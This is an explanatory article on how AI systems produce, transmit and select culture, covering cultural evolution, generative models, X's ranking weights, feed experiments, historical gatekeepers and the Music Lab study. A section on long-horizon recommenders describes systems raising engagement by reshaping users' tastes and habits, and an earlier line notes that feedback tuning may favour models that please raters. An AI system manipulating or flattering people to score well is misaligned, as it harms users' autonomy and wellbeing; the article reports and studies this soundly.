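# Culture produced, curated and selected by AI systems

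## How culture changes and where AI enters the process

Culture is the beliefs, practices, values, art and media that people learn from one another. For most of history, only people created culture, taught it to others and chose what to keep. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do part of each job. They write text and make pictures, music and video. They answer questions that people once took to a teacher or a book. They choose and order the posts, songs and films that social media and streaming services offer to each user. Researchers in several fields study how this affects taste, variety, authorship, creators' incomes and people's control over their own culture.

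Much of that research takes its vocabulary from cultural evolution, a field that studies cultural change as an evolutionary process and took its modern form in the 1970s and 1980s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Cultural Evolution* (2007), researchers in the field typically define culture as information that can affect behaviour and that people acquire from others through teaching, imitation or other social learning. Recipes, prayers and slang words all fit this definition. A cultural variant is one version of such an item, which competes with other versions for attention and repetition.

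### Variation, transmission and selection

An imaginary joke can show how culture changes. A teacher's printer jams before every deadline, and she tells the staff room that the machine isn't broken, it can smell fear. Her joke adds to variation, the existence of different versions of cultural items in a population. She combined existing jokes about spiteful machines with the common saying that dogs smell fear. *Creativity as emulation*, a paper on the psychology of creative work, argues that most invention happens this way, by modifying something that exists or blending things from two domains. A colleague soon tells the joke about a photocopier, which creates a second variant.

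Transmission is the passing of the joke from one person to another. Unlike genes, which go only from parent to child, a joke can also go from child to parent, between friends, or from a stranger to thousands of readers. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that culture changes faster when people learn from their peers than from their parents. Copies are rarely exact. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (Jansson, 2026) uses Little Red Riding Hood as an example. Retellings tend to keep the wolf, or some other predator, and the trick of impersonating the grandmother, because the rest of the story depends on them. The red hood and the contents of the basket are lost more easily. People retelling the printer joke would probably keep the fear but leave out the teacher.

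Selection occurs when people take up some versions more than others, so that a few become common and the rest fade. The staff may repeat the printer version because it is funnier, because the head teacher told it (prestige bias), or because everybody else is already telling it (conformity). A version can also die out by chance, as when the one person who remembered the photocopier version changes jobs.

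A large change in any of these processes can alter a culture. In *Machine culture*, Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023) illustrate this with examples from Europe between 1300 and 1600. Gunpowder from China brought new ways of fighting (variation), the printing press changed how texts reached people (transmission), and a revived interest in Classical ideals changed which art people valued (selection). They argue that AI acts on all three processes at once, and they call the result machine culture, meaning culture that machines mediate or generate. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) use the same framework to set out a research programme on societies of people and AI systems.

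### Generative models and new variants

A generative model is an AI system that produces text, images, sound or video. Developers usually build one in two stages. They first train it on a very large collection of human works. During this training, a large language model, which produces text, assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word in a passage. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the word the author actually wrote becomes slightly more probable. After an enormous number of these corrections, the model can continue almost any text plausibly. Image generators also learn from existing pictures, often by removing noise from a degraded picture with a caption as the guide. In the second stage, people compare several outputs and mark the better ones, and developers tune the model to produce more of what the raters preferred. This stage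 is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Brinkmann and colleagues liken it to a teacher picking the best of a student's attempts, and they warn that it may favour models that please their raters.

Because such a model learns from human works, many of its products recombine them. An early example was an avocado-shaped armchair that the image generator DALL·E drew on request. Some other AI systems depend much less on what people have done before. AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, began with records of human games and then improved by playing against itself. In 2016 it beat the champion Lee Sedol in four games out of five, with moves that startled professionals. Brinkmann and colleagues report that the quality of professional players' decisions, measured with a stronger program, had hardly improved since 1950 but rose suddenly afterwards. Players copied some of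 AlphaGo's moves, but its play also prompted them to find new moves that resembled neither older human play nor the program's.

Machine-made variants also include everyday writing such as press releases. *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) collects estimates of how much published prose was written with the help of a language model. By late 2024 the figure was roughly 14 percent of the text of United Nations press releases and up to 24 percent of the text of corporate ones. A press officer may have written the draft, asked a chatbot to polish it and approved every line, so these figures show that models contribute to the wording of public announcements, but not how much the models decided.

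### Chatbots and transmission

A chatbot is a program that converses with people, nowadays using a language model. It stores what earlier generations wrote, as a library does, but it also answers questions, explains and adapts to the person who asks. Brinkmann and colleagues therefore treat chatbots as a new channel of social learning that works partly like a book and partly like a teacher. Like any teacher, a chatbot can pass on the prejudices of its sources. For instance, language models have reproduced assumptions about whether a nurse or a doctor is a man or a woman.

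AI may already be changing how people speak. A preprint that Liapis and Panagopoulos cite found that words typical of chatbot prose have become more frequent in unscripted speech since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. The trend alone would be weak evidence, because words go in and out of fashion anyway. But the preprint also reports that people briefly exposed to a chatbot's word choices adopted them, which makes a causal link more credible. Liapis and Panagopoulos add that this kind of finding concerns who takes part in producing language. It is a separate and harder question whether the meanings of words are also shifting.

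People do not necessarily keep what they learn from a machine, so a chatbot can present an idea to millions of people without the idea lasting. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Sample Project* page describes a 2022 experiment in which participants could imitate an AI system's solution to a problem. The solution was better than the human ones but unintuitive. Later participants did not adopt it, and the improvement disappeared. According to *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, 2025), a machine's discovery lasts only if people can learn it and teach it to others without much difficulty, and can see that it works better. Where these conditions held, human groups understood the machine's strategies and preserved them.

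### Recommenders and selection

A recommender is software that chooses and orders items for each user. A typical one first narrows millions of videos or songs to a manageable number of candidates. It can look for items that resemble what the user chose before, so that a buyer of running shoes sees running shorts. It can also compare users. If two people have liked the same films and music, it may offer one of them a book that the other enjoyed, even if the book doesn't resemble those films or music. Next, a model predicts how the user would respond to each candidate, for example how likely she is to click, watch to the end or share. The recommender turns these predictions into a score, ranks the items by score and shows her the top ones. It then records what she does and uses that record in the next round of predictions.

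The designers of the score have to decide what to reward. They may want to reward a well-spent evening or a lasting enthusiasm for jazz, but software cannot measure these directly. It can measure engagement, which consists of user actions such as clicks, watch time, likes, replies and shares. Engagement then serves as a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that a system optimizes in place of what its designers or users want. Human ratings play a similar role when developers tune a generative model. Brinkmann and colleagues point out that engagement does signal value to both users and platforms. But engagement can also differ from what people want, as when they stop to look at things they would rather not have seen.

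Han and colleagues describe the recommenders of social media, streaming and shopping sites as "powerful cultural gatekeepers" because they affect which ideas spread and which stay obscure. Recommenders can also change whom people learn from. On X, formerly Twitter, researchers found that the "who to follow" feature disproportionately benefited the accounts that were already the most popular. A user who followed a suggested account could then keep seeing its new jokes, opinions and songs.

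People, in turn, select among AI products, and their ratings help determine how the next models behave. What they publish with the help of those models can then become training material. *Social Physics* (2026), a research manifesto, describes this as a loop in which models learn from human archives, produce new material and add to future archives. After a few rounds, it becomes difficult to tell whether a habit started with people or with models.

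### The dispute over selection

Some scholars reject the comparison with natural selection. In *An Evolutionary Framework for Culture*, the psychologist Gabora (2012) notes that Darwin had to explain how species adapt even though organisms generally do not pass on changes acquired during their lives. An animal that loses its tail, for example, does not have tailless young. Biological adaptation therefore depends on slow selection among inherited differences. In culture, people can pass on acquired changes, so once somebody had thought of putting a handle on a cup, later cups could have handles. Deliberate improvements therefore accumulate much faster than they would through selection among accidental copying errors. They are also far from random, because people draw on relevant memories when solving a problem. Gabora concludes that a selectionist theory has to treat people as "passive imitators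 and transmitters of pre-packaged units of culture". She still regards culture as evolving, but through a communal exchange of ideas in which everyone reworks what they receive.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records two related complaints about the analogy between cultural change and biological evolution. Fracchia and Lewontin argued in 1999 that the analogy leaves out power relations and the particular histories of groups, which they thought explained most of that change. The second complaint is that if people select songs according to their tastes, and their tastes depend on their history, then saying a song "was selected" may add little to what a historian could already say.

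Gabora's objection is strong against gene-like accounts of culture, but few researchers in the field hold the strictest version, on which ideas make copies of themselves much as genes do. Most use a looser framework, tracking how common different ideas, objects and behaviours are over time and studying why some spread, and the objection is much weaker against this approach. Richerson and Boyd, two of the field's founders, and Efferson (2024), in *Agentic processes in cultural evolution*, give deliberate innovation and adoption a large role alongside blind random variation and natural selection. Lewens (2024), in *Cultural Selection*, goes further and argues that one can explain how practices improve without appealing to cultural selection.

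That habit is the useful part because it connects what individuals do with what happens to a whole population, which is hard to work out by intuition. For example, a mild tendency to copy the majority can keep neighbouring groups different from each other for a long time. With AI, the same approach means asking whether a system has changed the supply of variants, how they spread or how likely people are to encounter them. Gabora's point still applies to the people involved. Someone who asks a chatbot for twenty slogans, rejects nineteen and rewrites the last has both invented and selected before anyone else sees the result.

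### Three separate claims

Three claims about AI and culture need separate evidence, because each could be true without the others: AI makes more of culture, AI chooses more of it, and people are losing influence over it. Discussions often conflate these claims.

The evidence for the claim that AI systems produce culture is the share of songs, images or press releases that a model produced or helped to produce. Upload figures from music services are evidence of this kind. A large share need not mean a large effect, because a service can hold a million songs that nobody plays. *On the connection between creativity and aesthetics* makes the general point that a new variant may not be adopted.

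Testing the claim about choosing requires comparing what people watch or read with a recommender to what they would have watched or read without it. The share of viewing that begins with a recommendation overstates the effect, since some viewers would have found the same film anyway. Brinkmann and colleagues regard measuring the effect as an open problem. Researchers studying "filter bubbles", the idea that algorithms enclose people in views they already hold, first treated the algorithm as decisive and later gave more weight to users' own choices.

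People lose influence over culture when their wishes have less effect on which culture survives. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that earlier technologies, including the printing press, still needed people to spread culture, and that AI may not. Supporting this claim would require evidence that what people want, praise or refuse now makes less difference than it used to. Figures on how much culture AI produces cannot show this, because a director who generates every shot of a film with AI and rejects most of them still has authority over the film. People could also lose influence over a culture with no AI-made works if human creators all wrote for a ranking system that nobody outside one company could inspect or change.

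## What ranking by engagement selects, and whether it changes people

The score by which a recommender ranks posts is usually a weighted sum. The recommender multiplies the predicted probability of each action, such as a like or a reply, by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁ × P(action 1) + w₂ × P(action 2) + … + wₙ × P(action n)

A model learns the probabilities from past behaviour, but the company's engineers choose the weights, and changing a single weight can alter a feed a great deal.

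### The weights on X

Platforms have mostly kept secret the weights they give to different kinds of engagement. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* reports that Twitter was the first major platform to publish its formula, in 2023. CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* repeats an early reading of that release, in which a reply counted 27 times as much as a retweet and a like counted half as much as a retweet.

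In August 2026 the company, by then called X, released much more of its code. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quotes a TechCrunch report that the release includes the ranking parameters. Social Media Today lists the main weights from an analysis by Truman Dickerson, a reporter at Business Insider:

| Predicted action | Approximate weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link to share it | 20 |
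| Replying, quoting, or sharing by direct message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Blocking the author | −31 |
| Marking "not interested" | −43 |
| Muting the author | −59 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

A hypothetical example shows how such weights affect ranking. A recommender has two posts to place in Ana's feed: a friend's photograph of a bicycle he has restored, and a stranger's claim that people from her town are too stupid to vote. The model predicts that she will like the photograph and argue with the stranger. For simplicity, the table includes only three actions, with X's weights for likes (0.5) and reposts (1).

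| Post | P(like) | P(repost) | P(reply) | Score if a reply weighs 5 | Score if a reply weighs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Insult | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.09 |

Lowering the reply weight from 5 to 1 puts the bicycle first instead of the insult. The order switches at a weight of 2, although Ana and the predictions about her stay the same.

The large negative weights make sense given how rare the actions are. Suppose the model also predicts a one in a thousand chance that Ana will report the insult. At a weight of −234, that lowers the insult's score by 0.234, from 0.29 to about 0.06, well below the bicycle's. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose writer went through the code with the help of AI, explains that the formula uses the probability that this particular viewer will like or report a post, not the number of likes and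 reports the post has already received. This corrects a popular misreading, in which people divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes.

The real model predicts about sixty things, and the sum is only part of the ranking. According to JOPR, the software then multiplies scores by 0.75 for posts from accounts the user does not follow, marks down repeated posts by one author, and spreads out posts that are too similar. Several Slashdot readers also objected that nobody outside X can check whether its servers run the published code. The weights are therefore good evidence of how the company says it ranks posts, but weaker evidence of what any given user sees.

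### Where engagement and preference part

Ranking by engagement assumes that what people do shows what they want. Researchers use "revealed preferences" for wants inferred from behaviour and "stated preferences" for wants that people report when asked. The two can differ because much online behaviour is fast and automatic, and people judge it differently when they stop to think.

*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* describes an experiment that compared an algorithm recommending what people actually wanted to read with one recommending what they ideally wanted to read. People were more likely to choose the first algorithm's recommendations and enjoyed them more. But they felt their time was less well spent, and they were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. If that reluctance holds outside the experiment, a company that counts only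 clicks may be losing customers while its clicks increase.

This is harder to show in a working feed, because users have already shaped it by choosing whom to follow. Someone who follows angry accounts will see angry posts in any order. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by comparing two feeds for each person. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the engagement algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts each participant followed. Participants then read both sets in random order, without labels, and answered questions about every tweet.

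Tweets chosen by the algorithm expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread, here among the chronological tweets). They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each. After reading them, people felt worse about the other side, by 0.17 standard deviations. Readers also reported more of every emotion on the questionnaire, including happiness. The researchers had guessed that the algorithm would leave users happier and less angry, since platforms test new versions for whether users come back.

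People may have wanted the angrier posts, so Milli and colleagues also asked users whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. In the published version of the audit, users only slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, and they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. Yet Twitter's internal tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. When the researchers re-sorted the collected tweets by what each user said they valued, anger and hostility fell, but the re-sorted feed may have contained more posts that agreed with the user's own views. The audit recorded reactions minutes after reading, and the platform's code and its owner's priorities have since changed, so it is best read as a careful measurement of one feed in one month.

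A later study suggests how the gap arises. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that 715 American users of X professed with those expressed in their feeds, using a standard psychological inventory of 19 values, such as tolerance and hedonism. The data date from September and October 2024, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). Posts from accounts that people followed reflected their values, but the algorithm tended to amplify posts that went against those values.

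Replies seem to account for much of this. People mostly liked and reposted things they agreed with, but they often replied in order to argue. Replies made up only 6.8 percent of interactions, yet the algorithm appeared to give them extra weight. In Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), Michael Bernstein, the study's senior author, said that people engage both when they agree and when they are angry, and that platforms misread both as a wish for more. The pattern was stronger among Democrats, but because the study is observational, it is unclear whether Democrats argue more or saw more posts worth arguing with.

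Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, agreed that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of "ragebait". He said that the company had since given it a "15x boost" for friends' posts, and that ragebait had fallen by an order of magnitude. JOPR found a smaller increase in the published code, where the reply weight rises fourfold, from 5 to 20, for original posts by people who follow each other. A change of that kind could still help, since people presumably quarrel less with friends, but the only evidence for the size of the improvement is Bier's statement.

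### Feeds that people build themselves

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026), young adults first had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then saw eight similar posts and divided ten coins among them according to what they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to sources that the rating service NewsGuard considered reliable, but they had not engaged with those sources more than with unreliable ones.

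Twenty people aged 19 to 24 went on to an interview. Each chose one of three fictional users, for example a young conservative or a liberal activist, and built a news feed for that person from a stock of 15 posts. The researchers compared these feeds with one that sorted the same posts by total engagement. They used rank-biased overlap, which measures how closely two rankings agree and gives most weight to the top places. The curated feeds agreed with the engagement feed less than randomly ordered feeds did. Someone who ignored popularity would match the engagement feed about as well as chance, so the participants were giving popular posts lower places.

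The study's design limits what one can conclude about young people in general. Participants designed feeds for strangers while explaining their values aloud to an interviewer, so they probably chose more responsibly than they would have for themselves. The researchers had also excluded the four people in the survey who showed no gap between what they clicked and what they wanted, and the engagement feed was the same for everyone, unlike a real one. The study still shows that people who click on poor material can recognize it and will demote it if asked.

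It also bears on Milli and colleagues' worry that feeds based on stated preferences would mostly show people opinions they already hold. The curated feeds mixed left-leaning and right-leaning sources about as much as the engagement feed did, but the pool of posts was deliberately balanced and the reader was imaginary. Milli and colleagues asked real people about tweets from their own timelines, so their more worrying finding is the better guide to a real feed.

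### How a few active users can steer a ranking

Engagement can also misrepresent a group, because some people engage much more than others. To study this, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) built a small news site, described in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*. In May and June 2025 they showed 432 Americans randomly ordered lists of ten articles about a single event related to a disputed subject, such as immigration or vaccination. Each person clicked on one article and then decided whether to like or share it.

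Moving an article up one place made people about 9 percent more likely to click on it. People preferred articles from their own side. Nearly half of those with the strongest views liked or shared what they had read, compared with 30 to 40 percent of moderates and centrists.

The researchers then let the clicks of 1,534 new participants change the rankings. Each click added 1 to an article's popularity, plus a bonus, η, if the reader also liked or shared it. A second parameter, λ, set the degree of personalization. Each action counted in full in the ranking for the reader's own political group (left, centre or right), but only 1 − λ times as much in the other groups' rankings.

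In the neutral condition, λ and η were both zero. Everybody saw the same list, and a click counted the same whoever made it. In the other condition, λ was 1 and η was 100. If a strongly right-wing reader liked an article, it gained 101 points on the list for right-leaning readers and none on the lists for other readers. More right-leaning readers then saw it near the top and clicked on it, including some with milder views.

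Left-leaning and right-leaning participants both clicked about 20 percent more often on extreme articles from their own side and 15 to 20 percent less often on centrist news. Centrists' choices hardly changed. Centrist articles had an average position of 2.4 out of ten in the neutral condition. In the other condition, they fell to 5.5 on the list for right-leaning readers, while extreme-right articles rose to 3.2.

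The experiment does not show which component mattered more, because the researchers switched both on together. Their simulations suggest that personalization did more to move the two sides' reading apart. Although there were 1,534 participants, the statistical evidence is limited because people in the same run influenced each other through the ranking, and there were only three runs per subject and condition. The results held when the researchers grouped clicks into blocks of 10 to 50, but three whole runs are too few for a significance test. The bonus of 100 was also extreme, but participants could like or share only once, and the researchers think the effect might be stronger on real platforms, which allow much more activity.

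D'Ignazi and colleagues measured clicks, so their study leaves open whether reading more extreme articles would make a person's opinions more extreme.

### Why a recommender might gain by changing its users

There is a theoretical reason to expect trouble here. Let s stand for a user's state, meaning her tastes, habits and the accounts she follows. If the recommender shows her item a, two things happen. She gives some amount of engagement, r(s, a), and her state may change to a new one, s′. A short-horizon system picks the item with the highest r now. A long-horizon system picks items so as to maximize the total over many visits, and that total depends on the states she passes through:

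r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + r(s₃, a₃) + …

A recommender system can therefore increase total engagement by showing a user something she likes less now, if that changes her so that she engages more later.

Suppose a man engages with 30 percent of gardening videos and 20 percent of videos about political scandals. A short-horizon system always shows him gardening, which averages 3 engagements over ten visits with one video each. Now suppose that seeing scandal videos on two visits would give him a habit, and he would then engage with half of them. Showing him scandal on all ten visits would average 2 × 0.2 + 8 × 0.5, or 4.4 engagements. A long-horizon system therefore gets more engagement by forming the habit, and its objective doesn't measure whether he is glad to have it.

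A system that ranks by engagement can also score higher by making people more predictable. Suppose someone wants jazz on half her visits and folk music on the other half. A system that can't predict which she wants will be wrong half the time. If she loses interest in folk, the system can recommend jazz every time and always be right, even if she enjoys jazz no more than before.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), an early formal treatment by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, used simple simulations to show that a learning system can come to improve its results by changing the people or data it deals with. Micah Carroll, who also worked on the Twitter audit, built on this idea in 2022 with Anca Dragan and others. They trained recommenders on simulated users whose preferences could change, and proposed estimating such changes before a system is deployed and penalizing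 them.

Evidence from deployed systems does not confirm the full theory. Researchers would have to show that a recommender selects items because of how they change people, which is difficult to see from outside. The rule that X has published mostly scores a post on the viewer's likely immediate response to it. Milli and colleagues note that later studies found viewers often reached extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, although many people had suspected that YouTube's recommendations gradually led them there.

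A ranking rule that optimises only for the short term can still affect people later, without any planning. X gives a predicted follow a weight of 4, so its ranking favours posts that are likely to make the viewer follow someone, and the accounts she follows affect what she sees afterwards. Companies also compare versions of their algorithms and keep those that bring users back. If one version happened to form stronger habits, it would tend to win such a test even if no designer intended it. An experiment can answer the separate question of whether feeds change people at all.

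### Switching the algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues ran such an experiment without X's help (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). X let its users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned active American users to one or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of these, 4,965 completed the final survey. About three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and the rest the chronological one, so the researchers could study the effects of both turning the algorithm on and turning it off.

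Switching users from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased their engagement and moved their opinions on current issues to the right. Compared with users who stayed on the chronological feed, they were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to view the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. About 25 percent of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with about 20 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

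On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations. That would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile, which is small for an individual but large for seven weeks on one app. The estimate is imprecise because it rests on only about 1,200 people, and the data are compatible with anything from 0.04 to 0.21. Most of the shift came from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

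X's algorithm had no measurable effect on which party people supported or on affective polarization, the difference in how warmly people feel towards the two parties. *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (University of St. Gallen, 2026) suggests that opinions about current issues shift more easily than political identity, which might take much longer than seven weeks to change.

The rightward shift matches what the feed contained. The researchers collected the first 100 posts that some participants would see under each setting. Posts by conservatives made up 17.1 percent of the algorithmic feed and 14.6 percent of the chronological one. Posts by political activists were also more common in the algorithmic feed, and posts by news organizations were less than half as common. The shift is therefore a finding about X in 2023, and a feed that promoted other material could move people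 in a different direction or in no consistent direction.

Switching off the algorithmic feed changed none of these opinions among people who had already been using it. Gauthier and colleagues trace this to the accounts that people follow. Users who had just moved to the algorithmic feed began following more conservative activists. If they had gone back to the chronological feed, the share of its posts that came from conservative accounts would have been about 60 percent higher than for users who had never left it. Long-standing users of the algorithm had presumably followed such accounts already. After the researchers switched it off, these users kept following the same accounts and reading many of the same people.

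### The Meta experiments of 2020

In the largest earlier test, run during the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the algorithmic one. The change substantially altered the political content of their feeds, and they used the platforms less, but the researchers detected no effect on polarization or political attitudes. Many people took this as evidence that ranking has little influence on opinion.

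The two results are compatible, because the Meta experiment only switched the algorithm off, and the X experiment also found no effect from doing that. If ranking influences people early, by helping to decide whom they follow, then removing it for experienced users will have little effect, even if it once influenced them a lot. Experiments in which people left Facebook altogether are consistent with this explanation, because leaving also cuts people off from the accounts they follow. One in 2018 reduced political polarization. Another, during the 2020 election, lowered reported support for Trump, but by too little to meet the threshold set in advance.

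It may also matter that X is an unusually political platform and that its owner's preferences may affect what its algorithm promotes. The null results on polarization do not rule out that a feed can affect it, since an experiment that moved hostile political posts up or down in X's feed changed how people felt about the other party.

The weakest point in the reconciliation is that people on X had chosen their original feed. The chronological users were slightly older, better educated and more interested in hard news. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the contrast between switching the algorithm on and switching it off, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups may differ in ways they did not measure, such as a desire for control. People who had avoided the algorithm might react more strongly to it. Randomly assigning new users to one feed or the other, before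 they had followed anyone, would separate these explanations.

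## How gatekeepers and recommenders decide which works succeed

Long before recommenders existed, small groups of people decided what most others could watch, hear and read. Sociologists call these people gatekeepers. In the twentieth century they included film executives, radio programmers, broadcasting officials and party functionaries.

### Four earlier gatekeepers

From the 1920s to the late 1940s, five companies, among them MGM, Paramount and Warner Bros., dominated American film. They made and distributed films and owned many of the best cinemas. An independent cinema owner who wanted a film with a big star had to rent a package of others with it, often before the studio had made them. This practice, called block booking, guaranteed screens for mediocre films and left few for outsiders. Executives chose films mainly by expected ticket sales, but from 1934 films also had to satisfy the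 Production Code, a list of moral rules that the industry's own censorship office enforced under Joseph Breen. Some filmmakers found ways round the Code. In *Notorious* (1946), Alfred Hitchcock had his stars break off their kisses every few seconds during a long embrace, so that none lasted too long for the censors. The Supreme Court outlawed block booking in 1948, in a case that also led the studios to sell their cinemas. Five years later Otto Preminger's comedy *The Moon Is Blue* made money without the Code's seal of approval.

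Top 40 radio, which spread across the United States in the 1950s, worked more like a modern ranking. Todd Storz, who ran a station in Omaha, and others had noticed that people kept playing the same few songs on jukeboxes, so they repeated a short list of hits based largely on record sales and jukebox plays. Record companies knew that a disc jockey could turn an unknown record into a hit, and some paid disc jockeys to play their records, a practice that became known as payola. After hearings in 1959 and 1960, Congress required stations to tell listeners when somebody had paid them to play a song. Record companies later hired independent promoters to persuade stations to play their records. Listeners who were tired of the hits could buy other records or, by the late 1960s, tune to FM stations where disc jockeys chose the songs themselves.

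John Reith, who ran the BBC from 1922 to 1938, thought popularity was the wrong standard for choosing programmes. Orchestras, lecturers and dance bands provided them. The BBC had a monopoly on British broadcasting and was funded by licence fees, so its staff could choose programmes they thought would improve public taste. "Few know what they want, and very few what they need," Reith wrote in 1924. On Sundays, when the BBC broadcast mostly religious and serious programmes, many listeners tuned to popular music on Radio Luxembourg. In the 1960s they turned to pirate stations on ships off the coast. The government banned these stations in 1967, and the BBC started its own pop station a few weeks later.

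In 1932 the Soviet Communist Party replaced the country's independent writers' groups with a single Union of Soviet Writers, which adopted socialist realism as its official method two years later. In practice this meant optimistic stories in which workers overcame difficulties under the Party's guidance. Editors and state censors decided what to print, and the union controlled access to flats, holidays and commissions, so an expelled writer could lose these as well as the chance to publish. But the Party needed writers to produce the novels, and some of them hid criticism in fables and historical settings. Boris Pasternak gave *Doctor Zhivago* to an Italian publisher, who released it in 1957, and the union expelled Pasternak the next year. Readers also copied forbidden works on typewriters and passed them on, a practice called samizdat, and could go to prison for it.

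### How popularity feeds on itself

Even gatekeepers with a lot of money at stake often choose badly. Salganik and Watts (2009) give several examples in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*. Eight publishers rejected the first Harry Potter book. MCA Records spent $2.2 million on the singer Carly Hennessy's first album, which sold 378 copies in three months. By one estimate, major labels lose money on 90 percent of the artists they sign. These failures are puzzling if hits are much better than other works, because experts should then be able to recognize them.

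Salganik and Watts argue that the cause is imitation. Major labels were releasing about 6,500 albums a year, far more than anybody could listen to, so people treated popularity as a sign of quality. People also like to know the same songs as their friends. For both reasons, a song that gets ahead early attracts more listeners because it is ahead. Social scientists call this cumulative advantage, or "the rich get richer".

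A small example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose two equally good songs, A and B, start with one download each, and each new listener chooses between them with probabilities proportional to their downloads so far. The first listener is equally likely to choose either. If she picks A, it has two of the three downloads, so the second listener picks A with probability 2/3. If he does, the third picks A with probability 3/4. The chance that all three choose A is therefore

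1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4

If the listeners ignored each other, it would be 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/8.

The gap grows as more listeners choose. By the time the songs have 100 downloads between them, every split from 1–99 to 99–1 is equally likely. In about half of all cases, one song will have at least three times as many downloads as the other, although neither is better. If people chose by tossing a coin, a gap that large would occur less than once in a million times. The first few choices matter most because one download at the start moves A's share from a half to two thirds, while one download after the first hundred moves it by less than one percentage point.

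### The Music Lab experiment

This is hard to show in real markets because we can't rerun them. For example, we can't test the claim that Harry Potter succeeded because it was what readers wanted. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) dealt with this problem in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* by running the same market several times in parallel.

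Researchers built a website, Music Lab, with 48 songs by unknown bands. The 14,341 participants came mostly from a site popular with American teenagers. They could listen to as many songs as they liked, rate them and download them. A fifth of the participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers measured a song's quality by its downloads in this group, where nobody knew what others had chosen. They randomly divided everyone else among eight "worlds", where participants could also see how many times earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in each world.

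The researchers did this twice, each time with about 700 people in each world. The first time, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. The second time, they appeared in a single column with the most downloaded at the top.

The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all songs have the same number of downloads and close to 1 when a single song has nearly all of them. In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the group that chose independently, and the ranked column produced more inequality than the grid. The researchers measured unpredictability by comparing each song's share of downloads in every pair of worlds. A song with 6 percent of downloads in one world and 2 percent in another would have a difference of 4 percentage points. The average difference was larger when people could see each other's choices, and larger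 still with the ranked column.

The best songs still rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, came first in one world and 40th in another.

The evidence for the effect of ranking is weaker than that for seeing other people's choices, because the researchers changed the layout and the order at the same time. Also, 74 percent of the second experiment's participants were female, compared with 36 percent in the first, though Salganik and colleagues did not think the difference in recruitment had much effect. Participants also had little at stake, and at least half downloaded nothing. But Salganik and Watts later repeated the ranked version with 2,930 mostly older people and found similar results.

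In a further experiment with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd astray*, researchers reversed the true download counts so that unpopular songs looked popular. Most songs' false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs eventually recovered. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how this can happen. If enough people ignore the crowd and choose what is best, the better option becomes more popular, which gives later people a reason to choose it too. But people must first come across the better song, and a ranked list makes that less likely for songs near the bottom.

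### What a ranked list adds

Reddit, a discussion site where users vote posts up or down, has a page called r/popular that shows everyone the same ranked list of posts. In *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media*, Chan, Choi and colleagues (2025) recorded the page's top 100 posts every two minutes for about eleven months and analysed 10,000 of them. Posts with many comments and recent votes tended to stay on the list longer. Among posts that had reached the top 50, one with twice as many votes in the previous ten minutes had 161 percent higher odds of still being there two minutes later. Posts nearer the top also attracted new comments faster, and a slightly larger proportion of those comments were toxic or later removed.

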